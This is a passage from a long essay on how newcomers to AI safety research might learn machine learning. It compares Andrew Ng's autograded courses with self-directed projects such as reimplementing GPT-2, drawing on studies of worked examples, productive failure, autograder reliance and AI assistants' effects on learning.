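The last comparison is the closest to a safety newcomer's choice between learning the tools first and picking them up during a project. It favours learning things one after the other for novices, but only 20 people took part. The other studies are small too. If the 17 database novices were split evenly between the two methods, the 95% range for their effect runs from about −0.1 to 1.9. Kalyuga also worked on several of the experiments he reviewed.

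A newer meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod (2025) supports the general pattern. According to *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, Learning and the Brain's summary for teachers, it combined 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. More support helped learners with little prior knowledge by 0.505 standard deviations and set back those with a lot by 0.428. The reversal was strongest in higher education. These averages are a better guide than the larger effects from groups of 20, and they are still large enough to matter when choosing a course.

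"Experienced" is a low bar here, because Kalyuga counts people as experts if they can do one specific kind of task fluently. He says even preschool children could be experts at folding paper. His trainees became experts in narrow areas within weeks. In one experiment on relay-circuit equations, they were already somewhat familiar with the material, and worked examples gave no advantage even at the start. By the end, solving problems was better than worked examples by 0.75 standard deviations.

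So someone taking Ng's courses may stop needing help with one topic while still needing a lot with another. A programmer, for example, may understand Python loops already but need overfitting explained at length. The Machine Learning Specialization puts sample code before graded exercises, the order that suited novices in the circuit-analysis study, though the research can't show that novices need five months of this format.

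### People who started with the courses

DeepLearning.AI publishes interviews with learners who did well. In *A Career in AI Felt Impossible*, a software engineer describes feeling like an outsider among the data scientists at his company, Draper. He says the specialization showed him what was "under the hood" of machine learning, and that he went on to understand academic papers and build his own projects from scratch. He now leads a team that forecasts demand for shoes. Aleksandr Gontcharov, the subject of *How a Mathematician Found Career Satisfaction With Deep Learning*, had a master's degree in mathematics and was hired for a machine learning role before he finished the Deep Learning Specialization. Geoff Ladwig, a hardware engineer, took Ng's deep learning courses, became a mentor on them, and later helped create the *Machine Learning Specialization*.

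The first account is the most useful here because the engineer describes moving from coursework to papers and independent projects, a step that safety researchers also need to take. But DeepLearning.AI chose all three people from more than a million learners, and none is described as working in safety. Two already had engineering careers and the third had a graduate degree.

Comparable accounts from people now in safety research are hard to find. This is only weak evidence against the courses, since researchers seldom have reason to write about the first course they took. Even a good collection of such accounts would leave out everyone who finished a specialization, failed to get into a bootcamp and went back to their old job. To measure how much the courses helped, someone would have to follow everyone who started one and compare them with similar people who began with a project.

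### Is the pace too gentle?

The Machine Learning Specialization is too basic for many people who want to work in AI safety. It assumes little background, so someone with a mathematics degree or several years in software will already know much of what Ng explains slowly. He tells people who remember his original course to go straight to the Deep Learning Specialization, which DeepLearning.AI aims at early-career software engineers and other technical professionals.

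Kirschner and colleagues describe research in which stronger students who chose a highly structured course tended to like it but learned less than they would have with less structure. The reviewer of that research suspected that these students expected to learn the material with little effort. For a software engineer, finding the first series easy and enjoyable is probably a reason to move on.

Engineers can also attempt each of Ng's graded notebooks before watching the lectures, then go back only for what they got wrong. In the circuit-analysis study, the more knowledgeable students did better when they tried the problem before looking at the example. Mathematics graduates can skip the explanations of derivatives and matrices, but they should be more cautious about skipping the coding, because many of them have never had to debug a program that runs without errors but gives the wrong answer.

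The objection that these courses are too slow doesn't hold for someone who learned to write a loop last month and last used algebra at school. They are new to programming, mathematics and machine learning all at once, so a pace that bores an engineer may be about right for them.

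## The case for starting with projects

Even at the right pace, a course gives beginners little practice at the decisions researchers regularly make. The engineer testing whether a model gives in to wrong answers had to decide what to count, check her own sorting model and design a control. In a graded notebook, Ng's team has already chosen the question, the data and the network, and made sure that an answer exists. People who favour projects think learners should start making these decisions early, because they won't get better at them by watching other people's decisions succeed.

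Daniel Ziegler, then a research engineer at OpenAI, and Catherine Olsson, then at Google Brain, made this case in Wiblin and Harris's *PhD or programming?* (2018), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. They advised listeners to start doing the thing they want to be good at and find out along the way what it requires. Ziegler took what he calls a "depth-first" approach, going straight to reproducing research papers and going back to learn probability, statistics and linear algebra when he needed them. Someone who starts with a project has to learn only the theory behind it, while a course has to cover whatever any of its learners might need.

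A project is also a quick test of whether someone likes the work. Research engineers spend much of their time finding out why something doesn't work, and a person who hates that is better off discovering it in the first two weeks than after five months of lectures.

### One project, step by step

Writing GPT-2 in PyTorch, starting from an empty file, and then showing that it works is a good first serious project. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, its weights are public, and its smallest version runs on a laptop. That version has 12 layers and represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of 768 numbers. At every position in a text, it scores each of 50,257 possible next tokens.

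She first has to turn a description of the transformer into code, and most of the difficulty is in getting the array shapes right. Two prompts of 10 tokens, with 768 numbers per token, make a 2 × 10 × 768 array. GPT-2 divides attention among 12 "heads", each using 64 numbers per token, so the queries become a 2 × 12 × 10 × 64 array. Comparing every token with every other then gives 2 × 12 × 10 × 10 scores. She also has to block the scores for later tokens, or the model could use the token it is supposed to predict. *Understand Transformers through Tensor Shapes*, which grew out of one person's notes on ARENA's transformer chapter, explains the network through these shapes. Writing this code trains her to build a program from a specification and decide how to divide it into parts.

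Next she loads the published weights. *Loading Pretrained Weights* explains that a PyTorch weights file is a dictionary that pairs names with arrays. The names in the file won't match the ones she made up, so she has to read someone else's code to find out where each array belongs. She will need that skill whenever she works on a model she didn't write.

The learner then compares her model with one known to work. The tutorial *Building GPT-2 from Scratch* uses Neel Nanda's version of GPT-2 as the reference and checks that both models predict the same next tokens on a few prompts. She learns to design a test by choosing the prompts and deciding how closely the scores must agree, since two correct programs can differ slightly through rounding.

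Suppose her model runs without an error but produces nonsense. Giving both models the same prompt and comparing the numbers after each stage is quicker than rereading all of her code. The lists of numbers that represent the tokens match, as do the first layer's attention weights and the values they blend. The numbers first differ after the next matrix multiplication.

The cause is in how she loaded the weights. In the copy of GPT-2 on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, the rows and columns of each matrix are the other way round from what PyTorch's standard layer expects. Most of the matrices had the wrong shape and caused an error when she loaded them, so she had swapped their rows and columns. This one is 768 by 768, so it fits either way round and PyTorch gave no warning.

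With that fixed, the two models produce the same next tokens, but their scores still differ by a few hundredths. She traces the difference to a function called GELU, which GPT-2 computes with an approximate formula and PyTorch computes exactly by default. She has to decide whether this matters, since it barely changes the text the model generates but could affect an experiment that measures small changes inside the network. Tracing the two faults has taught her to narrow down a problem when nothing has crashed, which is hard to practise in a course because the teachers have usually removed the faults in advance.

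Finally, she trains a smaller transformer of her own, with no reference to compare it with. arena-in-12-weeks' *Transformers from scratch*, a study guide to ARENA's chapter, includes this step. An untrained model should give all 50,257 tokens almost equal probability, so its loss (the measure of error that training reduces) should be about ln 50,257, or 10.8. If hers starts there and falls below 1 within a few minutes, she should be suspicious. She may have forgotten to block the later tokens, which lets the model copy the answer. She learns to judge whether a result is believable before anyone else has checked it.

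### How much help ARENA gives

ARENA participants do much the same project with more help, including explanations, partly written code, tests and full solutions. Students also write a transformer from scratch in Stanford's *spring2024-assignment1-basics*, which includes tests that check the model's outputs to within a set tolerance.

ARENA exercises therefore differ from a Coursera notebook only in degree. Participants write more of the code, use PyTorch, and can open the solution at any time because no grade is at stake. Even the learner with the empty file can check her work against the reference model until the last step, and she hasn't had to choose a research question.

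ARENA gives less help as the weeks go on, and participants spend the last week on their own projects. Participants told ARENA that the week on evaluations, in which they design tests of language models, gave them less immediate feedback on whether their work was on track. Some wanted clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance. The organisers are treating these as faults to fix, and they may be partly right. But the engineer in the invented week had the same trouble, and nobody could have given her a test to check her work.

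Seen this way, the disagreement between courses and projects is largely about how soon to take the help away.

### People who started with projects

The most striking case is Ziegler, who left a machine learning PhD at Stanford after two weeks and later spent about six weeks preparing for OpenAI's interview. He and a housemate worked through a list of about 50 papers on deep reinforcement learning, reading one or two a day, and he reproduced a handful of them. On some days he coded for 12 hours. OpenAI hired him, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation, also offered him a job.

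He had almost no experience of machine learning, but he had a computer science degree from MIT, had helped prove mathematically that a file system would never lose data, and had won his place at Stanford. The job market was also different in 2018, when OpenAI's safety team had about six people and was advertising for a software engineer who didn't need to know any machine learning. His six weeks show how quickly an excellent programmer could pick up machine learning, so his example is mainly useful to other excellent programmers.

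One listener tried to follow Ziegler's example. *Reinforcement Learning with OpenAI's Spinning Up* describes how the listener worked through OpenAI's free curriculum for about 15 hours a week alongside a full-time job. It took six months, or 360 hours, which the listener considers not far from Ziegler's total. The first three months went on learning missing prerequisites, which was something like taking a course, and only the last three on implementing algorithms. The listener was pleased with the result but still felt "very much a beginner".

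Matthew Rahtz chose to reproduce a paper with many components, in which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had trained agents using people's judgements instead of a fixed score. He describes the project in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, posted on his blog, *Amid Fish*, in April 2018. He expected it to take three months as a side project, and thought that estimate was pessimistic. It took eight months and cost him about $850 in rented computing, even though he also had access to his university's machines.

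Debugging the program until it worked in a supposedly simple environment took him four times as long as writing the first implementation. One fault, in how he scaled the rewards and the pixel data, delayed him by a couple of months because the part of the system that received the data seemed to be working well. Near the end, he reran a job that had succeeded and found that the same settings worked only one time in three. When each run took 10 hours, he learned to spend up to an hour thinking about possible causes before starting another, instead of trying the first idea that came to mind.

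Those are research engineering skills, and Rahtz says his engineering improved a lot. His research ability, which he had hoped to improve, didn't change much. He concluded that the harder part of research is finding ideas that are both interesting and feasible, and that he might have done better to read influential papers and write critical summaries of them. This weakens the strong version of the argument for projects, because a replication trains the learner to build and debug after the original researchers have already made the most important decision, which idea to pursue.

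ARENA has the best records of any programme of this kind. Its eighth round ran for five weeks in May and June 2026, and 26 people finished it. They rated their own skills out of 10 at the start and end and estimated how long they would have needed to learn each week's material alone.

| Week | Rating before | Rating after | Estimated weeks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 5.7 | 8.0 | 2.6 |
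| Transformers and interpretability | 3.7 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Language model evaluations | 3.7 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

ARENA participants' confidence that they could build a simple one-layer transformer from scratch rose from 6.6 to 9.2. One said the day spent building GPT-2 felt like "months of work in just a few hours". These are self-ratings from people who enjoyed the program, and ARENA didn't check them with a test at the end.

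The participants were also far from typical newcomers. ARENA selected them from 571 applicants using a coding test and interviews. Twelve had doctorates or were working towards one, and eight had already done some work or research in AI safety. After the previous round, which had about 370 applicants, ARENA described itself as "not a true entry-level" programme.

Six of the 26 had full-time safety jobs lined up at the end, but all six had their offers before the course began. Another six were applying for jobs, two of them because of contacts or openings they found through ARENA. ARENA's figures are good evidence that strong programmers find the exercises useful, but they don't show how much the exercises would help someone studying alone who has just learned Python, or whether these 26 would have done as well after a month of Ng's videos.

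### Failing first, then getting the explanation

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people learn theory more easily once they have a problem that requires it. Manu Kapur, a learning researcher at ETH Zurich who developed the theory of productive failure, told the World Economic Forum (2021) that the best order is to puzzle over a relevant problem first and then study the principles behind it.

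Tanmay Sinha and Kapur combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies in *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (2021). Students who tried a problem before being taught did 0.36 standard deviations better than those who were taught first. That puts the average student in the first group ahead of about 64% of the second.

However, both groups got the teaching, and only the order differed. According to Times Higher Education's *Using productive failure to activate deeper learning*, a teacher should follow the attempt by explaining the problem, comparing the students' ideas with the correct solutions and showing them what is critical. The problems are carefully designed, and probably few students spent as long as two months on one mistake, such as an error in scaling rewards. Most of the students were at secondary school or taking a first degree, in subjects such as mathematics, physics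 and medicine.

ETH Zurich has tried the method in one of its courses by setting optional problems before five key lectures each semester. About 60% of students did them. According to *Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021), the university's account, their pass rate was 20 percent higher than the usual 55%, which could mean 66% or 75%. But students who volunteer for extra work would probably have done better than average anyway.

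This conflicts with the research on worked examples, such as the circuit-analysis experiment in which novices did better when they saw the example first. But that was one experiment, and the 53 studies are stronger evidence, at least on average and for students who have a teacher. Neither body of research included people writing neural networks.

For someone learning about transformers, the research suggests spending an evening trying to implement attention and then reading a good solution. ARENA's exercises suit this well, as do Ng's notebooks if the learner opens them before watching the videos. The research offers much less support for projects that are never followed by an explanation.

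### Old material and no company

People who prefer projects also complain that so much of Ng's Deep Learning Specialization covers image networks, older language techniques and TensorFlow, when students could spend the same hours on GPT-2 and work only with transformers and PyTorch.

ARENA also updates its material much more often than DeepLearning.AI does. For the 2026 summer round, it added a chapter on alignment science and exercises on AI control, which aims to limit the damage a model could do even if it were trying to cause harm.

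This complaint has limits. ARENA also teaches convolutional networks, though for a few days at most, so it evidently considers them worth knowing. The choice of library also matters less than the hours spent. Ziegler prepared in TensorFlow and still got a safety job in 2018.

The other complaint is that the courses have no safety content and don't introduce learners to anyone in the field. DeepLearning.AI has a forum with volunteer mentors, but they are there to help with the notebooks and can't be expected to know whether an idea for a safety experiment is good. BlueDot Impact, by contrast, puts people in groups of about eight with a safety expert and introduces promising participants to hiring managers.

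ojorgensen, in *How to upskill in AI Safety after AGISF*, a short post for people who have finished an introductory safety course, ranks the ways of studying. Working in person with a mentor comes first, and working alone comes last by a wide margin. This was an impression rather than a finding, and the writer hadn't attended the main training programmes. It also counts against projects as much as courses, because someone building GPT-2 alone in the evenings has no mentor or colleagues either.

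ML Safety Scholars addressed both complaints while keeping coursework. In the summer of 2022, its students, mostly undergraduates, worked through lectures and assignments from MIT, the University of Michigan, NYU and Hugging Face, then took a safety course by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, according to the programme's page, *ML Safety Scholars*. The material was largely public, but the organisers added office hours, scheduled times for working together and $4,500 for each student who finished, according to *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program*. A final project was optional.

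Thomas Woodside, who managed the ten-week programme, wrote in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* that it had gone quite well and that many students had "noticeably accelerated" their safety careers. He was judging his own programme, and the longer-term surveys of students had not yet been done. Still, the programme shows that learners can take courses alongside other people.

People with jobs or families have some options too. The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) runs part-time for 14 weeks, and *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes its first round. arena-in-12-weeks centers on a weekly session in which learners work through ARENA's notebooks in pairs. It is free, but learners need to find a partner.

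### When a beginner gets stuck

An obvious objection to starting with projects is that beginners get stuck. A Coursera learner who doesn't understand something can watch another video, but someone whose own transformer produces nonsense may not know what to try next, and many people will give up without having learned much.

The Stanford student who wrote the seven-level guide estimates that it takes 700 to 1,400 hours and warns that following it alone will be "extremely difficult". The student adds that readers may well fail for lack of support, even if they have the ability, and recommends finding a mentor to meet now and then and friends to study with every week, perhaps with $20 at stake for anyone who hasn't read the paper they promised to. The guide includes courses as well as projects, so the warning applies to both. ARENA's participants had teaching assistants all day, yet one participant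 said the main benefit was the structure and motivation, more than the speed of learning.

Olsson similarly thinks PhDs go badly for people who have never worked without someone else setting the steps. Her suggestion to try unstructured work first where little depends on it, such as in a side project, supports starting with small projects.

A learner can avoid much of the stalling by choosing the project carefully. Rahtz advises against papers in which several parts have to work together, as his did. The GPT-2 project is a much safer choice, because the learner can find faults by comparing each stage with the reference model, and each check takes seconds instead of 10 hours. The Stanford student suggests deep learning projects of 10 to 20 hours, so that even a failed one takes only a couple of weeks of evenings.

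GPT-2 is still too hard for someone who has to look up how to write a loop. The seven-level guide suggests starting much smaller, by training a simple network on a standard task such as recognising handwritten digits.

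## Whether autograded notebooks build independence

Autograded notebooks keep beginners from getting stuck by giving them a lot of help, which teachers call scaffolding. People who favour projects worry that someone who always has this help never learns to work without it. They want learners to become independent, which means being able to choose a question, write the code from an empty file, find errors without an answer key and judge whether to trust a result.

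### What a learner gets and what a learner writes

Ng's team has written most of the program before a learner opens a notebook in the Deep Learning Specialization. *FAQ*, a help page on DeepLearning.AI's forum, describes notebooks that come with the data, named functions in a set order, and supporting files of ready-made functions for routine steps. Each graded function is a template, and the learner fills in the gap marked "YOUR CODE HERE".

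Before submitting their code, learners can compare its output with the expected result in the notebook and run the visible tests, which are usually in a file called public_tests.py that they can read. After they submit, the autograder finds each graded function by a tag in a comment, such as UNQ_C3, and runs it. It ignores graphs and printed numbers because "it only needs to call your functions" (*FAQ*). According to a reply in the forum thread *Improving Deep Neural Networks*, no AI model does the grading.

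Learners can't see the autograder's tests, but answers on the forum give some idea of what they check. When a learner complained that the grader had failed one cell without an explanation, saifkhanengr (2023), in *Week3 Assignment*, suspected a hard-coded value, a number that is right only for the notebook's own example. A function with such a value would pass the visible tests and fail only if the grader tried it on other inputs. In some courses the grader gives more detail. *TF-AT*, a troubleshooting page for another DeepLearning.AI series, shows an error message with the kind of value the grader expected and the kind it got.

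Some failures have nothing to do with machine learning. In *All my answers and tests are passing, but my grade is 0*, Mujassim_Jamal (2023) told a learner on the Machine Learning Specialization that an altered tag was the likely cause of the zero. *FAQ* has advice on missing Submit buttons and vanished work, and many of the threads that link to it are about the same problems. Tracking down a missing button is a kind of debugging, but the skill is of little use outside Coursera.

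Teachers who use autograders see both benefits and drawbacks. Slides from RIT (2025), a university in New York State, say hidden tests encourage students to debug and think critically. They also list "Fixed API, limited creativity" as a drawback, because students must use the function names and inputs their instructor chose. Another drawback is stress, since students tend to blame themselves when the tests are broken.

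The notebooks also spare learners some mathematics. Ng designed the Deep Learning Specialization for people who don't know matrix calculus, so they take on faith many of the formulas for backpropagation, the method for working out how much each weight contributed to the error. This gap matters more to someone who wants to invent a new training method than to a future research engineer, who can use PyTorch to compute the gradients automatically.

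### Checking a two-line function

Suppose an exercise in this style asks the learner to measure how wrong a spam filter is. The filter gives each message a probability of being spam. It gives 0.8 to a spam message (label 1) and 0.3 to a message that isn't spam (label 0).

The usual measure is the logistic loss. If p is the filter's probability, the loss is −ln(p) for a message labelled 1 and −ln(1 − p) for a message labelled 0. The loss is small when the filter is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. The first message has a loss of −ln(0.8), or 0.223, and the second −ln(0.7), or 0.357. The average is (0.223 + 0.357) / 2 = 0.290.

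The notebook provides the two probabilities, the two labels, and the function's name and final line. The learner writes the two lines in between, one to calculate the losses and one to average them. If she forgets to divide by the number of messages, she gets 0.580 and the visible test fails. She may notice that her answer is exactly twice the expected one and work out why, which is real debugging, though she has only two lines to search.

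Another learner divides by 2 because there are two messages, gets 0.290 and passes the visible test. A hidden test could catch the mistake by adding a third message that is spam and has a probability of 0.9. The three losses add up to 0.685, so the right average is 0.228, but his function gives 0.343.

Both learners fix their code. One of them then uses it to train a filter, tests the filter on 1,000 messages and reports 86% accuracy. Three hundred of those messages are near-copies of training messages, and the filter classifies all of them correctly. It classifies 560 of the other 700 correctly, so its accuracy on new messages is only 80%.

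The 86% also needs a baseline, a simple method to compare it with. Since 900 of the 1,000 messages are ordinary mail, a program that never flags anything would score 90%. Accuracy may be the wrong measure anyway. If users would rather see ten spam messages than lose one real email, the learner should have asked how much real mail the filter blocks.

The loss function is correct throughout, so testing it can't reveal the leaked test data, the poor comparison or the badly chosen question. Learners rarely have the chance to make these mistakes in a graded notebook, because Ng's team has already split the data and chosen the measure.

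### What each route practises

A replication leaves more of these decisions to the learner, but not all. The table compares autograded notebooks and replications on the four parts of independence.

| Part of independence | Graded notebook | Paper replication |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | No. Ng's team sets it. | A little. The learner picks a paper and decides which result to rebuild. |
| Building from an empty file | In pieces. The learner writes the inside of functions that already have names, inputs and an order. | Yes, including loading the data, training the model and saving the results. |
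| Finding errors without an answer key | Partly. The tests show which function is wrong, and the learner works out why. | Mostly. The published numbers show that something is wrong, but seldom where. |
| Judging whether to trust a result | Rarely. A passing mark usually settles it. | Often. The learner has to decide whether a difference comes from a bug, chance or the paper itself. |

The gap between notebooks and replications is narrower if the original researchers released their code, because a learner who gets stuck can look up the answer, much as in a notebook. Rahtz found that even a hard replication gives little practice at choosing a research question.

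The biggest difference is in the second row. A learner can fill in every gap in a notebook correctly without deciding what the functions should be. Someone starting with an empty file has to make those decisions, which also affect how easy it is to find errors later.

### How much code the learners wrote

*Syntactic and Functional Variability of a Million Code Submissions*, by Huang, Piech and colleagues, examines the programming exercises from Ng's original course, which opened in October 2011. More than 120,000 people registered, 25,839 submitted at least one assignment, and 10,405 submitted work for all eight assignments. These contained 42 coding problems, which gave the researchers 1,008,764 submissions to study.

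The average submission was 16.44 lines long, excluding comments and blank space. Only three problems, all about backpropagation, needed noticeably more. At that average, a learner who finished the course would have written about 690 lines (42 × 16.44) across 42 separate functions. That is enough to learn how each method works, but it gives little practice at organising a larger program.

The course website told learners straight away whether an answer was correct, and they could try again after a short wait. The tests ran each program on standard inputs and compared the results with the right answers. Learners' wrong answers varied widely. For one problem on logistic regression, 39,421 submissions produced 2,992 different sets of outputs. Even the simplest exercise, making a 5 × 5 identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere), produced 218 different sets.

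Many of these mistakes were rare. In a problem on linear regression, about 95% of the distinct outputs each came from ten or fewer submissions. Huang and colleagues considered writing comments for the 50 most common outputs for each problem. This would have covered at least 90% of students on almost every problem, but would typically have left one or two thousand students without complete feedback.

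The original course gave learners some practice in working independently. They knew that their code was wrong, but many had to work out why themselves. Today's notebooks give more help, since learners can read the visible tests and see the expected results.

Huang and colleagues also describe what such tests miss. Different misunderstandings can produce the same wrong output, and one misunderstanding can produce several wrong outputs. The tests also can't assess coding style. The million submissions contained over half a million differently structured programs, and a pass or fail doesn't show whether a program was clear enough for a colleague to use. That clarity matters for research engineers because they share their code.

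The study is unusually relevant because it covers Ng's own course, but the researchers didn't measure what anyone learned. It also describes exercises that learners completed in Octave fifteen years ago. The present notebooks have a similar design, with short functions and automatic tests, but their line counts may be different.

### Doing the exercises and watching the videos

Better evidence that exercises help comes from *Learning is Not a Spectator Sport* (Koedinger, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2015), a study of an introductory psychology course on Coursera. Learners could watch lectures, read pages and do interactive exercises that gave hints and feedback. Of the 27,720 people who registered, 1,154 took the final exam, and 939 of those had signed up for the exercises.

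The researchers used a program that looks for cause and effect in observational data. They estimated that doing one standard deviation more exercises raised quiz scores by 0.44 standard deviations, while the same increase in watching or reading raised them by only about 0.065. Learners spent an average of 21.6 hours on the exercises and 25.0 hours reading, so the exercises' larger effect wasn't due to their taking longer.

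The contrast was clearest at the extremes. Of those who watched a lot and did few exercises, 46% were in the bottom quarter on the quizzes, compared with 13% of those who did a lot of exercises and watched little. This is relevant to anyone who watches all of Ng's free videos but skips the notebooks.

But the quiz questions came from the same source as the exercises, so they may have favoured people who had done them. On the final exam, which the professor wrote separately, exercises alone looked less effective. Only 16% of people who did a lot of exercises but watched little reached the top quarter, compared with 31% of those who did a lot of both. According to the researchers' model, doing one standard deviation more exercises would raise the exam score by about 0.29 standard deviations through its effect on the quizzes (0.44 × 0.65).

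Learners also chose how much to do. The researchers controlled for a test at the start of the course, but keener learners may still have done more exercises and learned more for other reasons. The Hechinger Report presented the findings as evidence that active learning causes students to learn more. Koedinger and colleagues were more careful, saying that their data were correlational but that their methods supported a causal reading.

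The study therefore gives anyone taking Ng's courses good reason to do the notebooks, though answering psychology questions is different from programming. It doesn't help anyone choose between a notebook and a project, because building a transformer is also learning by doing.

### When students lean on the grader

Students can come to rely on an autograder instead of checking their own work. Teachers at the University of British Columbia noticed this in a third-year software engineering course, where pairs of students kept changing their code and resubmitting it to see whether their score went up. Baniassad, Zamprogno and colleagues (2021), in *STOP THE (AUTOGRADER) INSANITY*, tried to discourage this by penalising any submission that lowered a pair's score. A pair whose score dropped by two percentage points permanently lost one point from its final grade, though the teachers didn't count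 each pair's worst drop.

The researchers compared 163 pairs from the term before the penalty with 137 pairs from the term with it. Both groups did the same project, which had 42 tests.

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average submissions per pair | 8.96 | 4.62 |
| Pairs whose score fell at least once | 46% | 6.5% |
| Median grade | 97% | 96% |
| Average grade | 92% | 82% |

About a third of the students who answered a survey said they had tested their own code more. One admitted that in earlier courses with autograders, they just made changes and let the grader test them. If students at that level did this, beginners working alone on Coursera probably do too, especially since they can read the visible tests and run them as often as they like.

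Students in this comparison weren't randomly assigned, and the teachers made other changes at the same time, such as removing a 12-hour wait between grade checks and providing some basic tests. In the first term, the researchers couldn't tell a request for a grade from an ordinary upload of shared work, so they counted both as submissions, which may explain some of the apparent halving.

The 10-point fall in the average grade is also hard to interpret. Baniassad and colleagues suspect that the earlier grades were too high because students could resubmit without risk. But 12 groups reported stopping at 90 to 95% for fear of a penalty, and one strong team waited so long to submit that it missed the deadline. The researchers didn't give a test without the grader, which would have shown whether students had become better at finding their own errors.

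The project in that course averaged 1,056 lines of code, more than the roughly 690 lines in all 42 of Ng's original exercises combined, so a habit of relying on the grader would have mattered more there. An exercise that asks for two lines of code leaves little to test. The risk for Ng's learners is that they finish 26 graded notebooks without ever having to write a test, then start a project where nobody has written one for them.

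None of these three studies followed people from heavily supported exercises to work without support. Ng's own courses show what a notebook contains and leaves out, and Huang and colleagues counted the code that his learners wrote. The evidence that doing exercises helps comes from a psychology course, and the evidence of over-reliance comes from a software engineering course. Both effects are reasonable to expect in machine learning, but this evidence doesn't establish how large they would be.

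### What AI assistants change

All three studies were done before AI assistants could write good code. An assistant can now fill in almost any gap in a notebook, because the function's name, inputs and expected result make it very clear what the code should do. The autograder then gives the code full marks even though the student didn't write it.

Starting a project from an empty file no longer guarantees that learners will have to write the program themselves. GPT-2 is a well-known design with many public versions, so an AI assistant can write much of the code from a short description. The learner may end up with working code that closely matches the reference model without having decided anything about array shapes.

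In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran an experiment similar to a notebook exercise. They paid 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Each person had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs, with instructions, starter code and a short explanation of the ideas. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

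According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. Either way, the effect is fairly large, at 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, but everyone in it finished the second program, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

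The groups differed most on questions about debugging. People without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them, which the researchers think is how they learned. This suggests that struggling with code is useful, at least for tasks that take half an hour or less.

Shen and Tamkin then watched recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
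|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

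The seven people who asked only about concepts did about as well as the group without AI, and took only slightly longer than those who handed everything over to the assistant. Those who kept asking it to fix their errors were the slowest and learned the least. But the groups are tiny, and the 86% is the average of two people. People also chose their own approach, and someone who asks good questions may learn more under any conditions.

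The participants weren't beginners either. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, and all of them used Python every week. A newcomer who is also learning Python might lose more by letting the assistant do the work, or might gain more from being able to ask it questions. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and participants had to type requests into a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect greater harm from tools that write code without waiting for a question.

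### Good practice scores and poor exam scores

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem in a much larger experiment in high school mathematics. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms in Turkey took part in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some had an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot as a tutor, some had a version with safeguards, and the rest had only their textbooks and notes.

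*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews this and other experiments. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the textbook group on practice problems, then 17% worse on an exam taken without the chatbot. Students with the safer version, which gave hints instead of solutions, did 127% better in practice, and their exam scores weren't detectably different from the textbook group's.

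Neither version helped on the exam, despite the large gains in practice. Good practice scores show that a learner can solve the problems with the help available. The same applies to full marks on Ng's notebooks, particularly if an assistant helped. Finding out what the learner can do alone requires removing that help.

Other experiments show that this kind of harm isn't inevitable. Fan describes one with 211 participants, in which Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised later scores without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In trials with 1,222 people, however, Liu and colleagues found that scores without AI fell by about 0.42 standard deviations overall, mainly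 among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

The pattern is consistent, but researchers have mostly let participants decide how to use the assistant. The Turkish experiment is an exception, since the researchers chose which version each group got, but Fan points out that even they couldn't control how much thinking each student did. She concludes that the studies don't show whether AI is making learners in general more or less capable.

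*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) is closer to Ng's courses in subject, though its students programmed in a different language, C. It compared 29 students who used ChatGPT with 26 who didn't. Two days later, 41% of the ChatGPT group couldn't recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the others. But the students without AI had spent nearly twice as long on one task (11.4 minutes versus 5.9), so extra time may explain some of the difference. Remembering a line of code also doesn't show that a student can write a new program.

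### Whether coding by hand still matters

Research engineers use assistants too, so learners may be spending time on some skills they won't need. Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering exact syntax will matter less, and they left code writing out of their quiz. They tested whether people could read code, find errors and understand the ideas, because someone has to check what an assistant has written.

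In 12 of the 13 accounts from interviews with junior developers in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), developers no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to use, because AI answered those questions. They still asked about project conventions, business rules and software design. Most also felt that they learned less deeply with AI than by reading and trial and error.

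If safety research is similar, AI assistants are taking over the kind of work that students do when they fill the gaps in a notebook. Researchers still have to choose the question and judge the answer, and these are the parts of independent work that notebooks give students the least practice in. This is a stronger argument for projects than the old one about writing code from scratch.

Beginners may still need the small exercises. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who had fixed their own errors were better at finding errors afterwards. A learner who has never confused a sum with an average may not notice when an assistant does. The spam filter's misleading 86% would be even harder to spot, because the code runs without errors and the number looks good.

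### Doing it again from an empty file

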